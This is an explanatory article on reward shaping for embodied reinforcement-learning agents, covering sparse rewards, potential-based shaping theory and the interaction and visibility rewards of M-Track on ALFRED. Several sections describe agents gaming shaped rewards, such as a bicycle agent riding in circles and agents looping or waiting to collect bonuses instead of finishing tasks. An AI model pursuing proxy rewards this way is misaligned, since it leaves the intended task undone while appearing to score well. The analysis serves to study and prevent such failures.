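# Reward Shaping for Embodied Agents: Interaction and Visibility Rewards and Their Side Effects

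## Why embodied agents are given extra rewards

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to an agent's training, besides the reward for finishing the task, so that the agent gets useful feedback long before it can finish. It is especially common with embodied agents, which are robots and simulated characters that see a space through a camera and act inside it. The extra reward is usually for apparent progress, such as getting closer to the right object, looking at it or picking it up. Sometimes these behaviors don't help with the task, and an agent can then earn a lot of extra reward while doing the task badly. There is still a strong case for such rewards because of how these agents learn.

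### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At every step the world is in some state (where the agent stands, what it holds, where the objects are), the agent takes an action, and the training program hands back a number, the reward. An embodied agent almost never has the full state. It has a camera image and perhaps a memory of earlier images, and it has to choose from those. The rule by which it chooses is its policy. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Sensing, Social, and Motion Intelligence in Embodied Navigation*, describe the aim for a navigating robot as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where the return of an episode is

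$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is fifty steps away counts for about 0.61, and one five hundred steps away counts for less than 0.01.

The policy is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and policy-gradient training adjusts those probabilities. The agent makes an attempt, and the program compares the return that followed each action with the return it expected at that point. The difference is the advantage, written Â. The update then moves the network's parameters θ along the average of

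$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t,$$

an estimator that *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the most common. If the program expected a return of 2 and the attempt brought 5, the advantage is +3 and the action becomes more probable. If the attempt brought 1, the action becomes less probable.

The expectation comes from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict returns while the policy (the "actor") learns to act. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) summarizes the two algorithms that matter most here, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). A2C runs many copies of the environment in parallel and averages their gradients before each update. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its old value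 (20% is a common choice), moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) lists PPO among the most widely used algorithms for controlling embodied agents.

The training algorithm works on the sum of the rewards, so a point for looking at the right mug has the same effect on the gradient as a point for finishing the task.

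### Two tasks and two scores

Much of the evidence on shaping comes from two kinds of task. One is household instruction following, for which the standard benchmark is *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019). It has 25,743 English instructions for 8,055 demonstrations of chores in AI2-THOR, a simulator of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. A typical chore is to put a hot slice of potato on the counter, which means finding a knife and a potato, slicing the potato, heating a slice in the microwave and setting it down. The demonstrations average 50 actions and about 7.5 sub-goals.

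An agent in ALFRED has 13 actions: five for moving and looking, seven for handling objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off, slice) and one for stopping. To handle an object, it must also mark the object's pixels in the camera image. Some mistakes can't be undone. For example, an agent that slices the only apple in the room can no longer put a whole one in the fridge. The first models, which learned by copying the demonstrations, completed at most 4% of the test tasks in rooms they had trained in and about 0.5% in new rooms. People completed 91%. Papers such as *AtomTree* (2026) and *ESCAPE* (2026) still report results on ALFRED.

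The other task is image-goal navigation. The agent gets a photograph and has to go to the place where it was taken, in a building the agent has never seen. In *Think before Go*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a version in which the agent can step forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within one metre of the spot, and it has 500 steps to do so. Deng, Yuan and Fang (2026) object in *AnyImageNav* that this test is coarse because it ignores which way the robot faces, which matters if the robot has to pick up the object in the photo. By the coarse test, the task is close to solved on Gibson, a standard set of indoor scenes. Li and colleagues reach a success rate of 94.0%, and Deng and colleagues reach 93.1% with a system that needs no training.

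Those percentages are success rates (SR), the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. SR puts an agent that walks straight to the goal level with one that tours the whole house first, so navigation papers add a second score, success weighted by path length (SPL). Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, defined it as the average, over all test episodes, of

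$$S \times \min\left(1, \frac{\ell}{p}\right),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the episode succeeded and 0 if not, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and $p$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds half the time by the best possible route scores 0.5. So does one that always succeeds but walks twice as far as it had to. Many papers multiply the score by 100.

Anderson and colleagues also insisted that the agent use a dedicated action to signal that it is done, so that passing the goal by chance does not count as success. This rule matters for learning as well as for scoring.

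*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL does not penalize turning on the spot, since its formula counts only distance travelled. *StopWatch* (2026) argues that the shortest path is an unfair standard for a search task, because only an agent that already had the goal's location could follow it. Still, SR and SPL are very useful for studying shaping because they measure the task and leave out the extra rewards. If an agent's return rises while its SR stays flat, the increase is coming from something other than more frequent success.

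### What a reward for success alone can teach

The obvious reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 for everything else. This rewards exactly what the designer wants, but it is nearly useless at the start of training.

Take an ALFRED task with seven decisive actions, about one per sub-goal, and be generous: suppose the untrained agent always happens to be standing in the right place when each one falls due, and never mind marking the pixels. Choosing at random among 13 actions, it gets one decisive action right with probability 1/13 and all seven with probability

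$$(1/13)^7 \approx 1/63{,}000{,}000.$$

A random agent would match all fifty actions in the demonstration with a probability near 10⁻⁵⁶, but this underestimates its chance of success because many routes lead to the same result. The true probability for a real task lies somewhere between the two estimates. When Shridhar and colleagues ran the random agent, it scored 0% on every test set.

Until the agent first succeeds, every attempt returns zero. The critic soon learns to predict zero, so every advantage is zero and the gradient vanishes. The agent then learns no more from slicing the potato and dropping it next to the microwave than from facing a wall for the whole attempt.

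Shaping instead gives the agent a small reward for each of the seven decisive actions. The agent earns the first reward about once in 13 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Once it performs that step reliably, it earns the second reward about once in 13 attempts, and so on. Most of the case for shaping is that the attempts needed to discover each step now add instead of multiplying. The total falls from 13⁷ to roughly 7 × 13, or 91, plus whatever practice it takes to make each step reliable.

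Navigation has a similar problem, and the stop action makes it worse. For a goal ten metres away, the agent must take at least 36 steps forward to get within one metre. An untrained agent that picks evenly among four actions, one of which is "stop" and ends the episode, has a (3/4)³⁶ chance, about 1 in 31,000, of taking 36 actions without stopping. Its chance of reaching the goal is even lower, because it must also walk in the right direction.

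### GridToPix: the problem measured, and a way around it

In *GRIDTOPIX*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how much embodied agents depended on shaping by taking it away. They kept the network designs and learning algorithms that other researchers had used successfully, but removed the reward for progress. This left a terminal reward, which depends on the goal only at the end of the episode.

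The three tasks were point-goal navigation, furniture moving, and a small football drill with three attackers. In point-goal navigation, the agent gets the coordinates of its goal instead of a photo. In furniture moving, two agents carry an item through a room together and have to coordinate every step.

| Task and score | Trained on images, shaped reward | Trained on images, terminal reward | Grid world first, terminal reward |
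|---|---|---|---|
| Point-goal navigation, SPL (of 100) | 54.7 | 0.1 | 63.8 |
| Furniture moving, success | 58.4% | 0.8% | 24.6% |
| Football drill, game score | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The middle column shows the sparse-reward problem. After 50 million training steps, the navigation agent had, in effect, learned to choose "stop" as its first action. Jain and colleagues tried 15 configurations with different settings and random seeds, and reported the best.

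The last column shows their remedy. They first trained an agent in a grid world, a simplified copy of the environment that runs very fast and represents walls, goals and objects as symbols, so the agent doesn't have to learn to see. The grid-world navigator reached 94% success with the terminal reward alone. They then trained a second agent, in the full visual world, to imitate what the grid-world agent would do in the same position. The visual agent mostly carried out its teacher's actions at first, but gradually came to rely on its own, and at test time it had only the camera.

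Jain and colleagues suspect that the direct method fails because the agent has to learn to see and to plan at the same time, and each skill keeps changing while the agent learns the other. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the grid world allowed far more practice.

Starting an agent in a simplified grid-world copy of the environment is an alternative to shaping where somebody can build the copy, but how well it works depends on the task. In navigation, the agent that started in the grid world beat the one trained on images with shaped rewards. In furniture moving, the grid-world start raised performance from 1% to 25%, still less than half of what shaping achieved. Combining a grid-world start with shaped rewards and further practice on images worked better than either method alone, bringing furniture moving to 68.6%.

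Jain and colleagues wanted to do without progress rewards because these require an estimate of how far every possible state is from the goal. Making that estimate usually takes internal information from the simulator and can require a great deal of computation. In furniture moving, each location of the furniture corresponds to more than 400,000 states, so the task's designers had used a cruder distance that ignores obstacles. Checking whether the furniture has reached its goal is easy by comparison.

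### The usual sum

Most designers shape anyway, and their rewards look much alike. At each step the agent receives

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{success}} + r_t^{\text{progress}} + r_t^{\text{step}} + r_t^{\text{behaviour}}.$$

The success term is the task reward. The progress term rewards getting closer to the goal, and the step term is a small penalty that discourages unnecessary steps. The behaviour term covers anything else the designer wants to encourage, such as picking up the right object or having it in view, or discourage, such as bumping into walls.

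The standard reward for point-goal navigation, which Jain and colleagues list, gives an agent 10 for success and 1 for each metre it gets closer to the goal, and subtracts 0.01 for each step. Ignoring the discount, an agent that covers ten metres to its goal in 40 steps collects about 10 + 10 − 0.4 = 19.6. One that stops halfway collects about 4.8, whereas a success-only reward would give it nothing.

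*LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, 2026) still follows this pattern. It trains a four-legged robot to find a goal across terrain with pits and dead ends. The reward gives at most 1 in total for progress over a successful run and 1 for success, and subtracts 2.5 for a fall and 0.002 for each step. Removing either the success bonus or the time penalty did not measurably change the learned policy, which suggests that a well-designed progress term made the official task reward largely unnecessary.

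Newer kinds of agent also use extra rewards. *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) trains vision-language models with rewards for progress, efficiency and stopping correctly, and *ERA* (2025) sums success, sub-goal and behaviour terms. In *RDA* (2026), a language model writes the reward function and is instructed to use a weighted sum of components that encourage continuous progress, with a large one-time reward for success.

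Even small terms in such a sum can have large effects. The furniture-moving agents in the table above received a penalty of 0.02 for every failed action. When Jain and colleagues removed that one penalty, the success rate of the agents trained via the grid world rose from 24.6% to 44.5%.

Extra rewards can also improve one score while lowering another. In *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation*, Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022) trained agents to find a named type of object. They added a partial reward to the usual success reward and step penalty. The agent earned it for spotting the target or a large object that tends to be near it, and earned more at closer range. In the best of their four models, success rose from 65.5% to 77.1%, but the agents took longer routes, and SPL (success weighted by path length) fell from 24.4 to 15.0. Madhavan et al. suggest that this was probably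 because the new reward encouraged the agent to explore around the related objects before heading for the target. They do not regard this as a major drawback, since exploring is useful in a large and unfamiliar building.

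## When an added reward changes which behaviour is best

A shaping term is safe if the policy that earns the most with it is also the policy that earns the most without it. Many natural-looking bonuses are unsafe. A bonus for progress can reward an agent for approaching the goal again and again, and a bonus for being in a good position can reward it for staying there. Only potential-based shaping is safe in every environment, and designers often break the conditions it depends on.

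### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known failure comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

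A rough calculation shows how circling can earn more reward than reaching the goal. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal in one half of the lap and moves the same distance away in the other half, so each lap earns about 60. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 and ends the episode. The circling agent passes 1,000 on its 17th lap and can keep earning reward after that.

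### The same trap with four states

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to four states in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. The agent can move forward or back. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. With no discounting for now, an agent that goes straight from the first state to the goal gets 100 − 3 = 97.

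Suppose each forward move between the four states now earns a bonus of 3, with no added penalty for moving back. A forward move then gives a total reward of 2, and a backward move gives −1. An agent that steps forward and then back returns to where it started with a net reward of 1.

The alternative is to give each state a score and add the change in score to the agent's reward. Suppose the four states have scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a score of 0. A forward move still earns 2, but a backward move now loses 4, so the loop loses 2 in total, exactly as it did with no shaping. The move into the goal lowers the score by 9, so it earns 91 instead of 100.

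| Behaviour, starting in the first state | Task reward only | With a bonus for approaching | With the change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One loop, then the goal | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Ten loops, then the goal | 77 | 116 | 77 |
| Loops for 500 steps, never the goal | −500 | 250 | −500 |

With the approach bonus, each extra loop adds a point. In an episode of 500 steps, the best plan is to loop 248 times and enter the goal on the last step, for a total of 354 points. Even an agent that loops for the whole episode and never reaches the goal earns more than twice as much as one that goes straight there.

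Discounting can hide the problem because it shrinks the value of later loops. With γ at 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 and the straight route about 103, so the bonus does no harm. With γ at 0.999, looping is worth about 501 and the straight route about 106. Looping is also better at 0.99 if the goal reward is 40 instead of 100, since looping is then worth about 51 and the straight route about 45. A bonus that was safe can become unsafe when the designer changes another setting.

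### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that rewarding the change in a score is safe in general. The score is a function Φ, called the potential, that gives a number to every state. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, it receives the task reward plus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem is that adding this term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential and whatever the task reward.

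The proof comes from writing out the sum. Over three steps, the shaping term adds this to the return:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)].$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these cancel. The two terms with $\Phi(s_2)$ cancel in the same way. What remains is $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$. Over $N$ steps, if $G$ is the return from the task reward alone and $G'$ is the return with shaping,

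$$G' = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the episode goes on forever, $\gamma^N$ shrinks towards zero, so the term with $\Phi(s_N)$ vanishes as long as the potential is bounded, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to moving an object against gravity, where the energy needed depends on where the object starts and ends, not on the route.

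This shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best, so a policy that is nearly optimal with shaping is also nearly optimal without it, as Klassen points out. It also preserves the ranking of actions in each state. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the agent's policy, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$, which shifts the value of every action in that state by the same amount.

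The potential terms cancel along any path the agent takes, so the agent does not have to know the state. For embodied agents, this means a simulator can compute the potential from the robot's exact position even if the robot has only its camera.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a loop can earn shaping reward under potential-based shaping but gains no advantage from it, which corrects the common overstatement that a loop can earn none. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and γ is 0.99, an agent that stands still ten metres away receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step. Over an endless episode, these rewards have a discounted total of 10. An agent that walks to the goal collects the same discounted total in shaping rewards and also gets the task reward.

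The theorem does not specify which potential to use. The ideal potential for each state is the highest return the agent can still obtain from it, because the best action then has a shaped value of zero and all others have negative values. These returns are unknown before training, so designers estimate them. For a grid world in which 80% of moves go where the agent intends, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to approximate the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

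They also built a potential from sub-goals, for a grid in which the agent had to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. With $n$ sub-goals done and $t$ an estimate of the steps to the goal, the potential was

$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t.$$

If $t$ is 40, the potential rises from −36 at the start to −28 after the first flag, then to −20, −12 and −4, so the agent gets 8 for each flag. For this to work, the state must record which flags the agent has collected. A household chore with seven sub-goals would need a similar record. Designers can also base a potential on the camera's direction, as in the repaired facing reward of OVRL-v2, an image-goal navigation agent.

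### In what sense no other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a shaping term does not have the potential-based form, adding it changes which policy is best in at least one environment. Such a term may be harmless in a given environment, but a designer who knows nothing about where actions lead can guarantee that the best policy stays the same only by using the potential-based form.

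Designers usually know something about the environment, such as that a robot can't jump from the kitchen to the bedroom in one step. The original proof needed to allow for such jumps. Jenner and colleagues closed much of this gap by proving that the potential-based form is still the only one that is always safe for a designer with partial knowledge, such as one who knows that the environment is a grid but not where the walls are. Their proof requires that, wherever two next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them by its action.

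A designer who knows the environment exactly has more freedom. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much. A new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as the old one if there is a function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s),$$

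with equality for the actions that were optimal before and for no others. Here Ψ(s) is the best return obtainable from state $s$ under the new reward. The condition is that the old best actions still achieve that return and all other actions fall short of it.

With γ at 0.99, the approach bonus in the four-state example meets this condition when the goal reward is 100 but not when it is 40. However, checking the condition requires knowing the best actions, which are what the agent is trained to find.

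### When waiting pays more than finishing

Some bonuses reward the agent for being in a situation, for example for having the target in view. Suppose an agent can finish the task now for a reward of $R$, which ends the episode, or wait and collect a bonus $b$ on every step. Waiting forever is worth

$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

Waiting therefore earns more than finishing when $b/(1-\gamma) > R$, or equivalently $b > (1-\gamma)R$. For a task reward of 10, the break-even bonus is 0.1 with γ at 0.99 and 0.01 with γ at 0.999. Any penalty per step of waiting is subtracted from $b$. If finishing takes another $k$ steps that earn no bonus, the task reward is worth $\gamma^k R$ instead of $R$. With γ at 0.99, an agent 40 steps from a reward of 10 earns more by waiting if the bonus is above about 0.067.

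Most training episodes have a time limit. With $N$ steps left, waiting until time runs out beats finishing now when

$$b\,\frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma} > R,$$

or, without discounting, when $Nb > R$. Take a task reward of 10 and γ at 0.99 again. With 500 steps left, the break-even bonus is 0.101, almost the same as for an endless episode. With 50 steps left, it is 0.25.

An agent that can tell how much time is left does better by waiting and finishing on the last step. Delaying the finish by one step gains $b$ and reduces the task reward from $R$ to $\gamma R$, so delaying is better whenever $b > (1-\gamma)R$, however few steps remain. Without discounting, any positive bonus is enough. This behaviour may not show up in the usual scores at all, because the success rate would not fall, and neither would SPL if the agent waited without moving.

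Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, connect such bonuses to the theorem. A constant potential of $-b/(1-\gamma)$ gives the agent a reward of $b$ on every step except the one that ends the episode. On that step the potential has to return to zero, so potential-based shaping gives the agent $b/(1-\gamma)$, which equals the value of all the bonuses it gives up by finishing. An ordinary per-step bonus leaves out this final reward, which is why it can make waiting the best policy.

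### Two conditions that practice often breaks

**The potential must be zero wherever an episode ends.** The term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ disappears in an endless episode, but in a finite one it stays, and its size depends on where the agent ends up. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.99, the first brings 990 and the second 109.9. The agent should prefer the first ending for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though it has no task reward.

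Setting both final potentials to zero removes the problem. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last move is not enough, because the difference can then reappear in the states just before the endings. The rule also applies to episodes that a time limit cuts off. The last state of such an episode needs a potential of zero there, but can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in other episodes.

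The standard reward for point-goal navigation breaks this rule. An agent that stops halfway along a ten-metre route keeps the 5 points for the metres it has covered. If the potential were minus the distance to the goal and went to zero at the end of the episode, stopping there would raise it from −5 to 0 and earn another 5 points. Every agent would then collect 10 points of shaping reward wherever it stopped, so only the task reward and the step penalty would separate success from failure.

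Breaking the rule that final potentials must be zero can help an agent explore. Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, consider tasks in which the only task reward comes at the goal. With final potentials of zero, all attempts from a given start that miss the goal have the same return, however close they come, so the agent has no lasting encouragement to explore near the goal. Cipollone and colleagues therefore keep non-zero potentials for the agent that explores, and train a second learner on the task reward alone from the same experience. The second learner still converges to an optimal policy.

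**The discount factor must appear in the difference.** Grześ notes that rewarding the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), loses the general guarantee when training discounts later rewards. This reward exceeds the correct term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), by (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step, which amounts to a per-step bonus for being in states with high potential.

Suppose an agent stands next to the goal, in a state with a potential of 20. The task reward for finishing is 10, the potential at the goal is 0 and γ is 0.99.

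| Return from this state | Finish now | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 10 | 0 |
| Correct shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −10 | −20 |
| Plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −10 | 0 |

Correct shaping subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward for every step it waits, so finishing remains 10 points better than waiting. The plain difference subtracts nothing, which makes waiting the better choice. Omitting the penalty works like adding a bonus of 0.2 per step, twice the break-even bonus for a task reward of 10.

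The error is often much smaller. The progress reward in point-goal navigation, 1 for each metre gained, is also a plain difference. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that moves 25 centimetres closer and then 25 centimetres back gains 0.25 and then loses 0.2475 after discounting. The net gain of 0.0025 is less than the usual step penalty of 0.01.

### What a finite training run finds

The theorem is about which policy is best. It doesn't determine which policy a training run finds, because a run starts from a poor policy and stops after a limited number of steps. Shaping is useful because it affects that outcome.

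Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner that gets only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates of $Q(s,a)$. The result applies to algorithms such as Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate for every state and action and corrects the estimates from experience. Bahrpeyma notes that the exact equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks, which most embodied agents use.

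An agent's initial value estimates can speed up or slow down learning with a shaped reward. Müller and Kudenko tested the ideal potential, the highest return obtainable from each state, in a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, every optimal move has a shaped reward of zero and every other move a negative one, so the immediate reward shows which moves are best. Learners whose estimates all started at 0 converged quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. When estimates start too high, every action initially turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all. When they start too low, a mediocre action can look like an improvement, and the agent keeps choosing it.

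Even the sign of the reward can mislead a learner. With γ at 0.99, two possible potentials are 50 minus the distance to the goal in metres, and minus the distance. They differ only by a constant, so if both are zero at the end of the episode, they have the same best policies. But for an agent ten metres from the goal, a 25-centimetre step towards it earns −0.15 with the first potential and +0.35 with the second. The second potential can also reward moving away from the goal. At 30 metres, a same-sized step away earns +0.05. Standing still would earn more, and approaching the goal more still, but an agent has to try those options to find out.

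Müller and Kudenko prove that any continuous potential gives some moves the wrong sign in this way. They suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, chosen to match the learner's initial estimates. This made shaping more effective in their experiments, including some with neural networks. But it can also make every ending look too attractive or too unattractive, so they consider it less suitable for short episodes.

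In the bicycle example, training may have found a policy that was not the best one. Under the simple reward assumed earlier, the circling agent earns 60 for every 188 metres it rides, about a third of what it would earn by riding straight over the same distance. Circling can earn more in total only because it never has to stop. This advantage outweighs the slower earnings only if a reward at the far end of the 1,000-metre ride keeps more than about 68% of its value after discounting. With γ at 0.99, the agent would have to cover the whole distance in fewer than 39 steps, or more than 25 metres per step. If the real reward was similar, the agent probably rode in circles because circling was easier to discover while it was still learning to balance, not because it was the best policy.

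Skalse and colleagues observe that practical algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Potential-based shaping preserves this ranking when its conditions hold. Penalising the bicycle agent for riding away from the goal would have removed the net reward from each lap, whether or not circling was ever the best policy.

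## Interaction and visibility rewards in household instruction following

A household agent must reach the right place, face the right object and interact with it correctly. A reward for getting closer doesn't train the agent to do the last two. In *One Step at a Time*, Song, Kil and colleagues (2022) added a reward for each when they trained agents on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated chores, and they published the formulas.

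The main part of M-Track is a task tracker. ALFRED describes each chore in about six sentences of instructions. Agents that read them all at once often skip a step or keep wandering after finishing one. M-Track turns each sentence into a milestone, such as "navigation, sink" or "interaction, tomato", shows the agent one sentence at a time, and moves on when the agent reaches the milestone. For a navigation milestone, an object detector must find the target in the camera image and estimate that it is within 1.5 metres, the agent's reach. For an interaction milestone, the agent must also act on the target.

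Song and colleagues attached the tracker to two agents. One uses an LSTM, a network that carries memory from step to step. The other is adapted from VLN-BERT, a transformer built to follow directions through buildings and described in *A Recurrent Vision-and-Language BERT for Navigation* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Song and colleagues trained both agents with and without the tracker, using the same four-part reward.

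### The four terms

| Term | Size | Positive when |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | +1 or −1 | the action brings the agent closer to its current target, measured in a straight line |
| Interaction | +1 or −1 | the action matches the reference interaction |
| Visibility | +1 or −1 | the target is within reach |
| Stopping | +3 or −3 | the agent stops with the whole chore complete |

The navigation and stopping terms come from Hong and colleagues, who gave 2 points for stopping within three metres of the goal and subtracted 2 for stopping anywhere else. Song and colleagues raised this to 3 and made it depend on completing every part of the chore.

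VLN-BERT had learned only to navigate, so its reward did not encourage it to pick anything up. The interaction term was meant to teach the agent when to handle an object and when to keep walking. With the visibility term, Song and colleagues wanted the agent to learn to face an object before trying to act on it. To pick up a mug, the agent has to mark the mug's pixels in the camera image, which it can't do with its back to the mug, even if it is standing next to it.

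All four terms depend on information from the simulator, such as the true distance to the target and the correct next interaction. ALFRED's leaderboard rules allow this during training, but in the test rooms the agent may use only its camera images and the instructions.

### One object, six actions

To see how the reward terms add up, suppose a mug lies 2.1 metres directly behind the agent. Each turn is 90 degrees and each step is 25 centimetres, so the agent needs two turns, three steps forward and a pick-up.

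Song and colleagues did not write out the full sum, so the calculation has to assume when each term applies. They did say that the visibility reward is paired with the interaction reward, and that acting on the right object earns 2 points in total. Picking up a mug brings the agent no closer to it, so a navigation term of −1 would reduce that total to 1. The ledger therefore applies the navigation term only to moving and turning, and the interaction and visibility terms only to handling. The last column shows the total if the visibility term applied to every action instead.

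| Action | Distance afterwards | Navigation | Interaction | Visibility | Total | Total with visibility on every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 2.10 m | −1 | | | −1 | −2 |
| Turn right | 2.10 m | −1 | | | −1 | −2 |
| Step forward | 1.85 m | +1 | | | +1 | 0 |
| Step forward | 1.60 m | +1 | | | +1 | 0 |
| Step forward | 1.35 m | +1 | | | +1 | +2 |
| Pick up the mug | 1.35 m | | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
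| Sum | | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 | 0 |

The agent loses a point for each turn, because turning on the spot does not reduce the distance. The visibility term returns one of the two lost points, but only at the pick-up, four actions after the second turn.

When the mug is behind the agent, the navigation term gives −1 for turning round and also for walking forward, which takes the agent further away. The equal penalties don't make turning a mistake, but to prefer it, the agent has to learn that better rewards follow, which depends on the critic's predictions.

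The visibility term also increases the penalty for a badly timed pick-up. An agent that tries to grab something while the mug is still behind it loses 2 points instead of 1, so the gap between a right and a wrong interaction grows from 2 points to 4.

If the visibility term applies to every action, it can more directly reward the agent for facing an object. Suppose the mug is only one metre behind the agent. The second turn brings it both into view and within reach, so the visibility term's +1 cancels the navigation term's −1 for that action.

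The ledger fits the LSTM agent best, because that agent chooses each turn and step individually. The VLN-BERT agent chooses one of eight views around it, and the program then carries out the turns and steps needed to get there. If the training program calculated one reward per choice, the VLN-BERT agent could turn round as part of a move without an extra penalty.

### What the formulas would reward

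The points below come from analysing the formulas. Song and colleagues did not report agents that exploited them.

The reward for success is a small part of the total. The demonstrations average about 50 actions. Suppose 10 are correct interactions, 28 are steps towards the target and 12 are turns or changes of camera angle. The agent earns 20 + 28 − 12 = 36 points for these actions and 3 for stopping with the chore complete, for a total of 39. An agent that does everything except the last interaction and then stops gets 34 − 3 = 31, about 80% of the full return, despite failing the chore. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final 3 points are discounted to about 1.8 at the start of the episode.

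A successful stop earns 6 points more than a failed one. The agent loses the same amount by taking three steps away from the target instead of towards it.

The smaller rewards do no harm as long as they lead towards finishing the chore. When they favour other behaviour, the agent will usually pursue them instead. *AtomicRL* (2026) reports a related problem in robot manipulation, where rewards for whole subtasks worked better than denser rewards for progress within them with one of the two training algorithms tested. It suggests that dense rewards help most while the policy is poor, but may later dilute the signal from final success.

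The navigation term is not potential-based. An agent that turns right four times ends where it started but loses 4 points, whereas potential-based shaping would give a total of zero, ignoring the discount. The term also depends only on whether the distance shrank, not on how much, so some loops gain reward when moves differ in length. VLN-BERT, for example, originally jumped between fixed viewpoints in a building. If three short jumps take it closer and one long jump takes it back, each lap adds 3 − 1 = 2 points.

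Hong and colleagues warned that the agent could learn a longer or even cyclic path to collect more reward. They added a reward for staying close to the reference path and a penalty for leaving the target after coming within a metre of it. In the more successful of their two versions, these additions shortened the average path in new buildings from 12.89 to 12.01 metres and raised the success rate from 62.15% to 62.75%. The gain was small, so cycling was probably not a serious problem there. But those routes take only about five moves, whereas a chore in ALFRED takes ten times as many actions. Song and colleagues list the progress and stopping rewards among the terms they adopted, but not these two corrections.

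The same trick fails for an agent that walks in equal steps on a square grid. Each step towards the target earns a point that the matching step back loses, and each turn loses another point, so pacing back and forth reduces the total reward. A detour loses reward only for its extra turns. For example, three steps sideways around a kitchen island lose 3 points, and the three steps back regain them. The navigation term therefore works much like a reward for net progress with a penalty for turning.

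In their main text, Song and colleagues say the visibility reward requires the target to be within reach and in the agent's view, but their printed equation includes only reach. Taken literally, the equation would reward an agent for standing within reach of the target while facing away from it, which is the behavior the reward was supposed to correct.

The missing condition matters most if the visibility term applies to every action. An agent could then walk four steps towards the mug, turn round, walk four steps away and turn round again, while staying within reach. It would earn 8 points every 12 actions. By the break-even rule for waiting, with a discount factor of 0.99, this beats finishing the chore unless the remaining rewards are worth more than about 67 points. Requiring the agent to see the mug removes this gain, because it has to look away from the mug to retreat.

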